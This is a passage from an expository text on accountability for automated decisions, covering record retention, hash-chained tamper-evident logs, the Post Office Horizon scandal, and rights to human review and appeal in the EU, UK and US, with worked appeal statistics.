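Trade secrecy is another obstacle. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system was another company's intellectual property. But the sample record contains no formula and is still useful. If a dispute depends on the formula, an independent expert could examine it under a duty of confidentiality.

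Companies also keep their records for different lengths of time. Suppose the lender keeps its records for 25 months, the fraud vendor keeps its records for six, and the bureau keeps its snapshot for three. Anyone who needs all of them has three months to get them. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and the information it used to evaluate her, for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. She has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the lender could delete the evidence almost three years before her deadline.

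The lender can deal with much of this by contract. It can require vendors to keep their logs for as long as it keeps its own, to supply them within five working days, and to suspend deletion when an applicant complains. Having the vendor send a complete record with each result is safer still, because the lender then has its own copy if the vendor goes out of business or the two companies blame each other.

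### Logs that reveal tampering

An organisation facing a complaint has a reason to improve its records after the fact. A tamper-evident log can expose such changes by means of a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and altered data almost certainly produce a different one. In a hash-chained log, each hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

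hash of entry *n* = *f*(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

A toy version of *f*, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The hash starts at zero. Suppose someone at the lender later changes the third entry, the time Hale had the file open, from 45 seconds to 420.

| Entry | Value | Original hash | Hash after the change |
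|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Debts as % of income | 34 | 034 | 034 |
| 2. Credit score | 644 | 882 | 882 |
| 3. Seconds the file was open | 45, changed to 420 | 219 | 594 |
| 4. Decision (2 = refused) | 2 | 535 | 160 |
| 5. Day of notice | 4 | 749 | 124 |

The third hash was 219, the last three digits of 7 × 882 + 45 = 6,219. After the change, the total is 6,594, so the third hash becomes 594 and every later hash changes too. Someone could easily cheat this toy formula by adjusting another entry until the last hash matched the original. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with them.

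However, whoever controls the log can recalculate the later hashes and present a consistent chain that ends in 124. Someone outside the lender can detect the change only if they have a copy of the original hash of the third entry or a later one. A copy of 882 would not help, because the lender calculated it before adding the third entry. The lender could print the latest hash on the refusal notice, or send it to its regulator every evening. The company Surety began publishing hashes in the classified section of *The New York Times* in the 1990s, so that nobody could quietly replace them. The hash alone need not reveal anything about the applicant.

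A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true when somebody made it. If Hale types "payslips checked" without opening them, the log preserves his false statement. If nobody enters the payslips at all, the omission leaves no gap in the chain.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The UK Post Office's Horizon system shows how badly vendor-held records can fail the people they concern. Horizon is an accounting system, not an approval system, but the Post Office used its data to decide who owed money and whom to prosecute. Fujitsu developed and supplied the system, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Postmasters, many of them self-employed, ran most of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office held the postmaster liable.

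Some of the losses that Horizon showed were false. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concludes in the first volume of its report that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the system could show such losses. It also finds that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known of these errors. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system.

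#### Who could see and alter the accounts

A postmaster could see the branch's own transactions and some reports, but not the full audit data, which Fujitsu held. The Post Office could request this data, but had to pay more if it exceeded the number of requests allowed by its contract. Expert witnesses for both sides later agreed that a postmaster could not always trace the cause of a shortfall from the reports available in the branch.

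Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a case brought by about 555 postmasters, the High Court's judgment on Horizon found that staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data. In the first version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction that looked as if the postmaster had made it. For several years, Fujitsu's logs of its most powerful user accounts recorded who logged on and off and when, but not what they changed.

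#### What the courts heard

From 2000 to 2013, the Post Office itself prosecuted postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales on the basis of Horizon data. Other authorities brought cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. In every case, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the prosecution asserted or implied that the data were wholly reliable. Courts in England and Wales had begun to presume that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. To rebut that presumption, a defendant often needed evidence that only Fujitsu had.

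The Post Office did little to test the assurances it gave. In 2010 it commissioned an internal review of Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* recounts from the inquiry's hearings that the reviewer asked the Post Office's IT team and Fujitsu staff, who told him the system was reliable, and did not investigate the alleged faults.

In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had not disclosed bugs he knew about. Nobody shared this advice or its substance with the board. A closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) attributes this to poor procedures and to lawyers who did not grasp the advice's full significance, not to a deliberate attempt to hide it.

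Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert in the civil case, argued that a software error would probably affect many branches and produce so many corrections that somebody would soon notice it. In the technical appendix to its judgment, the High Court rejected this as supposition, because one known bug had remained in the system for five years. Some faults appeared only under a combination of conditions, including how fast a postmaster carried out certain tasks. A fault like that could easily go unnoticed in a report of total corrections, even if it was ruinous for one branch.

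#### What followed

Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands responsible for losses that did not exist. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions together in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

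The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report concentrates on the postmasters' suffering and on redress. It leaves the detailed evidence about who knew what to later volumes, which the inquiry plans to publish together. Those volumes had still not appeared in late November 2026, when police said they were focusing on 15 suspects (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*).

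Better logs of Fujitsu's remote access would have helped show who changed an account. A hash chain, with copies of the hashes held by postmasters, could have exposed later changes to the archive. But neither would have stopped Horizon from recording a false loss. Horizon's first version extracted its audit data after transactions had left the branch, so an error at the counter could enter the archive looking like a genuine transaction. The postmasters needed their own expert with access to Fujitsu's fault reports and audit data, and they got much of that only by suing.

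### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The EU has postponed this requirement, along with others. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates in use.

For systems that identify people remotely by physical features such as their faces, the article requires the log to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. The list does not include what those people saw or why they agreed. The article has no such list for credit-scoring logs.

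Article 19 requires the system's developer to keep the automatic logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial law requires. A company that kept its logs for only six months could delete the log of a 3 March refusal in early September, just before the woman complained.

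The developer and the deployer must each keep the logs "under its control", but these articles do not require them to use the same case number or combine their logs into one record. The Act would probably not have applied to Horizon, because Horizon is conventional accounting software.

### How record-keeping changes an organisation

Laws and contracts can require records, but staff change how they work once they know what the system records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on an idea from the information scholar Philip Agre, who in 1993 used "capture" to mean reorganising work so that computers can track it. An organisation breaks an activity into units, defines how they fit together, makes staff work that way, installs recording tools and then analyses the results. "Accountability capture" is the same process when its purpose is to give an account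 to somebody.

At the lender, this might mean replacing Hale's typed reason with a menu. The lender could then count reasons easily, but the counts would be less accurate. A reviewer with an unusual case would have to choose the nearest option, as Poland's job counsellors did when their software had no option for homelessness.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Many organisations kept records mainly for their own purposes. Monitoring or improving the system's performance was mentioned by 74% of respondents, and legal or regulatory compliance by only 31%. Records kept to help engineers find faults may not help an applicant challenge a refusal.

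The effects on staff were mixed. Fifty-eight respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 considered the changes positive. Some said that employees had become more careful, but 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. A log of every change would expose this if the auditor looked at the changes and not only at the current figures.

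The survey cannot show how common such behaviour is. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform, and most had five years' experience or less. Participants described many kinds of algorithmic system, not only approvals. Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 23% would be consistent with a true figure between about 16% and 32%. People may also be reluctant to report falsified records, or may not know about them.

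### The costs to privacy

A log of a reviewer's work can easily be used to manage the reviewer. In the same survey, 47% said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described colleagues who became depressed or less focused. If the lender ranks its reviewers by time per case, it will encourage the quick confirmations that the log should help to detect. It could instead measure time only in a sample of cases and forbid managers to use those times in performance reviews.

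Applicants have more to lose from a leak. The record of a refused mortgage can include payslips, debts and an unproven suspicion of fraud. Cobbe and colleagues warn that police and surveillance agencies may want such records too. They recommend access controls, encryption and a further log of who opened each record.

Deleting data early protects people from these risks, but it can destroy evidence of mistakes. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force that, to protect privacy, deleted the images of people its facial recognition system did not recognise. This made it harder to assess whether the system was fair, because nobody could examine those cases.

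A lender can reduce the conflict by keeping full files for fewer people. If it handles 500 applications a day and refuses 50, it could keep every document for the refusals and for a random 5% of the approvals. That is about 72 full files a day instead of 500, and the sample of approvals still allows some comparison. For the other approvals, it could keep the versions, results and decisions for as long as the law allows and delete supporting documents that no other rule requires. The drawback is that the lender would hold more personal information about refused applicants, who got nothing from it, than about most approved ones.

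The lender should therefore delete their documents once the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed. It can do this without breaking a hash chain if it stores personal data separately and enters only a hash of each file in the chain. Before hashing a file, the lender adds a secret random number to it so that nobody can test guesses about its contents. After the lender deletes the file and the number, the chain still shows that the file existed and when the lender logged it, but nobody can use the chain to reconstruct the decision.

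## Rights to human review and appeal

A complete record helps a refused applicant only if someone has to reopen her case. Several laws now give people a right to human review or appeal, but they differ on what the reviewer must consider, how quickly the review must happen, and whether the outcome can change.

### From notice to remedy

In the first example, a bank's software rejected a loan application from the woman who worked abroad. The bank's policy counts foreign earnings, but the software had no field for them.

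To appeal a rejection, an applicant needs to know the specific reason for it. If the organization tells her "We found three months of credit history and no income," she knows to send her payslips. She can't answer "You did not meet our criteria" because it doesn't identify what was missing or wrong.

The payslips must then reach a reviewer who is free to disagree with the software. He has to apply the bank's written policy to her evidence. If he may only check that the software applied the cut-off correctly, he will find that it did and confirm the refusal. It also helps if he did not make the original decision, since people are reluctant to conclude that they were wrong.

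The review needs a deadline that fits the loan applicant's reason for borrowing. If she is buying a car and the seller will hold it for ten days, a thirty-day review is too slow. She might also need relief while she waits, such as a promise to keep the interest rate open. Relief matters even more to someone losing a benefit or an account, because they are worse off every day the review lasts.

Finally, the bank has to correct the fault at its source. If the reviewer grants the loan but nobody adds the missing field, the software may refuse her again when she applies for a credit card. The Texas woman whose Medicare help stopped after an automatic update won her hearing, but a later update removed her from the programme again.

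### Appeals that failed in Indiana and Michigan

In 2006 Indiana gave a group of companies led by IBM a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion to modernise how it handled applications for food assistance, Medicaid and cash aid. Call centres, online forms and a central document-scanning office replaced the caseworkers most applicants had dealt with. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the state denied about a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three.

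Many notices gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. This could mean that an applicant had forgotten a signature or missed a phone call, or that the scanning office had lost a page. Applicants had to guess which problem it was before they could fix it.

Eubanks describes how Omega Young missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid in 2008 because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. Young had told the call centre that she could not come, but the state cut off her benefits for failing to cooperate. She appealed, and won on 2 March 2009, the day after she died.

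Indiana cancelled the contract later that year. In the class action *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the state's supreme court held that the notices violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the government, because they did not adequately explain the reasons. The ruling applied to everyone who received such notices, but it came more than two years after the contract ended.

Michigan's unemployment agency made claimants disprove accusations of fraud. From 2013 to 2015, its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared what claimants and employers had reported and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without human involvement. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. If the claimant did not reply, or chose an answer that the software treated as an admission, it issued a finding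 of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Failing to respond counted as evidence of fraud, and the 30 days for an appeal could run out before people knew they had been accused.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made on its own, and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. That review helped people who had never appealed. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. By then the earliest findings were about nine years old.

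### Human review and explanations under the GDPR

If a bank's automated system refuses an EU resident's application and no person took part in the decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the applicant the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under the European regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must be able to change the decision and must consider any new evidence the applicant sends. The bank generally has one month to act on the request, or three if it is complex.

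But she has this right only if the decision was solely automated. If a loan officer had genuinely considered her application before refusing it, Article 22(3) would not entitle her to a second opinion, even if the officer never saw her payslips.

A person contesting a credit score needs to know how the company calculated it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough because she could not understand it, and a detailed description of every step would not be concise enough.

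The Court suggested that the company might instead explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that twelve months of repayments on her file, rather than three, would have raised her score above the cut-off. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The company can no longer withhold the information just by claiming secrecy, as SCHUFA tried to do.

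This kind of explanation would tell the returning emigrant how to improve her score. But like a US refusal notice, it might not reveal that the bank ignored her foreign earnings.

#### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The package's postponement of AI Act duties is already law, but its data protection changes are not. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

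An early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A summary by SCL, a technology law society, lists several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22, though it may not cover every change. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report by two committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026)).

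As of 24 November, negotiations were still on hold until Parliament adopted its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Article 22 applies as before until a new EU law takes effect.

#### The UK's version

The UK has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most serious decisions automatically without relying on the old exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, so a purely formal sign-off should not remove these rights.

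These rules have applied since 5 February 2026. Since 19 June, organisations have also had to offer a way to complain about their use of personal data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. The Act therefore makes automated refusals easier to introduce and relies more on people to challenge them afterwards.

### EU rights for borrowers and platform workers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers rights against the lender, which avoids the problem with SCHUFA, which could change a woman's score but not give her a loan. Article 18(8) of the directive, reproduced by the legal website Lawplayer, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. A consumer can request a clear explanation, express her view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the loan decision.

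The directive's right to a review applies even when the processing is only partly automated, so a bank cannot avoid a review by having a clerk sign the refusal. According to a summary by the European Parliament, lenders must also base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income and expenses. The returning emigrant could argue that software with no field for foreign earnings does not meet this standard.

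However, the reviewer works for the lender, and Article 18(8) sets no deadline for the review and does not require the lender to keep an offer open. The directive also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, so it would cover her first loan application but not her attempt to buy a house.

Member states had to adopt national laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023)). A consumer cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private bank. If her country misses these deadlines, she must rely on the GDPR or on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

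Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring, when a decision based on them seriously affects a person. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives no right to a review. It does not cover fraud detection, which the Act leaves off its high-risk list. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is unclear whether someone refused a loan can rely on it before those duties apply.

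The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's, goes furthest. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day it takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it cannot. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

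The directive does not guarantee pay during the review, so a driver who waits two weeks for an answer may lose two weeks' income. The review is still much quicker than waiting for a regulator to fine the platform.

### Due process and state rules in the United States

American law lets some people keep their benefits while they wait for a hearing. New York City used to stop welfare payments first and hold a full hearing afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a hearing had to come first, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on. The recipient must also receive detailed reasons, have a chance to present evidence and question hostile witnesses, and get a decision from an impartial official who relies only on the evidence and the rules.

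Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed three factors: the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Automation can change the second factor. An error rate that seems tolerable when caseworkers decide each case is harder to defend when one fault affects thousands of people.

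Under federal Medicaid rules, a state must usually give at least ten days' notice before ending coverage, and coverage continues if the person asks for a hearing before the end date. The state normally has 90 days to reach a final decision. But this protection depends on the notice reaching the person in time, and the state may recover the cost of the extra coverage if the person loses.

Due process limits only the government, so it does not apply to private banks. Some states have added rights against companies. In Minnesota, a person can question the result of profiling that led to a serious decision, learn the reason and find out what she might have done to get a different result. If the company used inaccurate data, she can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. Federal credit reporting law does not link correcting the data to reconsidering the decision.

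Companies that already use automated systems for serious decisions must comply with California's rules by 1 January 2027. A company must generally let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. Both states exempt much of the data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, so someone refused a loan may have fewer rights than someone refused a tenancy.

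The table compares the main rights with what an appeal needs.

| Right | Reasons | Review of the decision | Deadline | Relief while waiting | Correction at source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request | Yes, if solely automated | One to three months | No | Wrong personal data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | On request | Yes, by the lender | None stated | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request | No | None stated | No | No |
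| Platform Work Directive | By the day the decision takes effect | Yes, by the platform | Two weeks | No | Yes, including the software |
| US Medicaid rules | Before coverage ends | Yes, at a hearing | Usually 90 days | Yes, if requested in time | No |

### How many people appeal and how many succeed

Some of the best data on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that people can choose instead of traditional Medicare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

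That makes about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. About 3.6 million refusals were not appealed. If only one in ten of these was wrong, about 360,000 wrongful refusals remained in place, nearly as many as were reversed on appeal.

Newer figures cover 2025 but don't include how many people appealed. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The rate was 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare Advantage rate is lower than the 2024 rate, but success rates may not have fallen, because the new data cover only the largest insurers and exclude urgent requests.

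Centene overturned more than 90% of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. Insurers may omit the number of appeals from their published 2025 figures, so a company that lists a 0% success rate might have rejected every appeal or received none.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals. Of every 1,000 requests, the insurers therefore refused 120 and reversed about 20 of those refusals on appeal, while nobody appealed about 98.

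The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its refusals on appeal. According to the American Hospital Association, some overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation, a more intensive service, ranged from 14% to 86%.

A successful appeal does not prove that the original refusal was wrongful. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Half of Denials Get Reversed* relays a Bloomberg report in which an executive at an Illinois medical group said that about 60% of the group's successful appeals involved administrative problems, such as missing records. The insurer may have judged the original request correctly if the doctor's office forgot to send a record, but the refusal was the insurer's mistake if the insurer lost it, and the patient has to wait in both cases.

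### Why success rates mislead

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 requests and 20% of the refusals are wrong. Appeals come from 10% of the 20,000 people it wrongly refused and 1% of the other 80,000. Reviewers grant 90% of the appeals from the first group and reject all the others. Of the 2,800 appeals, 1,800 (64%) succeed, but 18,200 wrongful refusals remain in place.

The second column of figures in the table shows what happens if both groups are five times as likely to appeal.

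| | Few people appeal | More people appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals from people rightly refused | 800 | 4,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Success rate | 64% | 64% |
| Wrongful refusals that stand | 18,200 | 11,000 |

Both insurers have the same appeal success rate, but the second leaves 7,200 fewer people with a wrongful refusal. The success rate alone also cannot show how many refusals were wrong. In the first column, 64% of appeals succeed although only 20% of refusals were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

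A low success rate is just as hard to interpret. If the first insurer's reviewers granted only 30% of the deserving appeals, its success rate would be about 21%. The insurer could present this as evidence that it seldom makes mistakes, even though its reviewers upheld most of the mistakes that were appealed.

To estimate the total number of wrongful refusals, the insurer has to examine refusals that nobody appealed. The first column includes 97,200 of these, of which 18,000 are wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about 93 wrongful refusals, enough to reveal a serious problem. An insurer that studied only appeals would also learn little about the people least likely to file one, such as those who are very ill or cannot read the notice.

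### When other remedies work better

An individual appeal suits a dispute about one person's circumstances, but when the same fault affects thousands of people, waiting for each of them to find it makes little sense.

In 2023 US officials found that software in about 30 states was checking Medicaid renewals for whole families when it should have checked each person. A child who was still eligible could lose coverage because a parent had not returned a form. The federal government required those states to restore coverage, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get it back without having to appeal.

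Reopening similar cases can also take much less staff time per correction than handling individual appeals. In the invented example, if each appeal takes two hours, the first insurer spends 5,600 hours to correct 1,800 refusals, or about three hours per correction. Suppose 12,000 of the wrongful refusals share one cause, and a search for it finds 15,000 possible cases. At 15 minutes each, staff can check them all in 3,750 hours, or about 19 minutes per correction.

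The search depends on records that show which rule stopped each request and on a cause that a computer can find. Staff could easily search for newborns who lost Medicaid in their first year, but not for every applicant whose doctor wrote an unclear letter.

A group lawsuit is useful when the organisation denies a common fault, or when no single file reveals it. One rejected job applicant cannot show that software treats older people worse, but a comparison of thousands of applications might. In the EU, approved organisations can bring certain cases for consumers, and a non-profit group can take data protection complaints to a regulator for the people it represents, as happened in the Uber case. Group lawsuits are slow, though, and compensation is a poor substitute for medical treatment. A court can do more good if it orders the organisation to stop using the faulty rule while the case continues.

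An outside ombudsman works better when the dispute is about one person's circumstances and the organisation will not reconsider. A customer with an entry on a shared fraud list may need someone who can make the bank produce its evidence and remove the entry. The service is usually free and does not require a lawyer. But the ombudsman's authority over the bank may not extend to a vendor or another company that keeps a copy of the data.

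If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In Medicaid plans run by private insurers and in the federal marketplace, a patient who loses the first appeal has to ask for any further review. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that automatic review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to examine first appeals more carefully. This might partly explain why they overturn a larger share of appealed refusals, but the plans also cover different people and treatments.

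### Appeals are slow, costly and open to abuse

Opponents of broader appeal rights can cite the delays in Indiana and Michigan as well as the cost of review. If the invented insurer gave all 100,000 refusals a two-hour review, the work would take 200,000 hours, or a year for more than 100 full-time employees. Customers or taxpayers would eventually pay for this, and staff who hear hopeless appeals cannot spend that time on deserving ones.

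AI may increase the number of appeals. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, a teacher with a rare cancer whose insurer refused several times to pay for a liver transplant. She got approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and received the transplant in May 2026.

Suppose such tools persuade 40% of the wrongly refused people in the invented example to appeal, and 10% of the rest. The insurer then receives 16,000 appeals instead of 2,800. Of these, 7,200 succeed, so the number of wrongful refusals that stand falls from 18,200 to 12,800. The success rate also falls, from 64% to 45%, which might be mistaken for a sign of abuse. An insurer worried about the workload would do better to reduce its wrongful refusals than to make appeals harder.

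Some people abuse the appeals process. A benefit claimant who knows he is ineligible could appeal just to keep receiving payments for a few more months. Recovering the money afterwards discourages this, but the risk of a large bill may also deter eligible people from appealing if they are not sure they will win. A government can reduce both problems by hearing these appeals quickly and recovering money only from people who acted dishonestly.

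Fees can also deter abuse if they fall on the right party. Since April 2025, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has charged law firms and claims companies £250 for each complaint after their first ten in a year, and less if the complaint succeeds. Consumers still pay nothing, so the fee discourages firms from filing weak complaints in bulk without deterring a customer with one serious complaint.

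The EU may also restrict requests for personal data, which people often need before they can appeal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as when a person sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. This test is narrow, but a driver whose account an app keeps suspending might have an honest reason to send several similar requests.

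According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), the Commission's original proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. If a company could reject such requests too easily, drivers might lack the evidence to contest a suspension, even if they had the right to do so.
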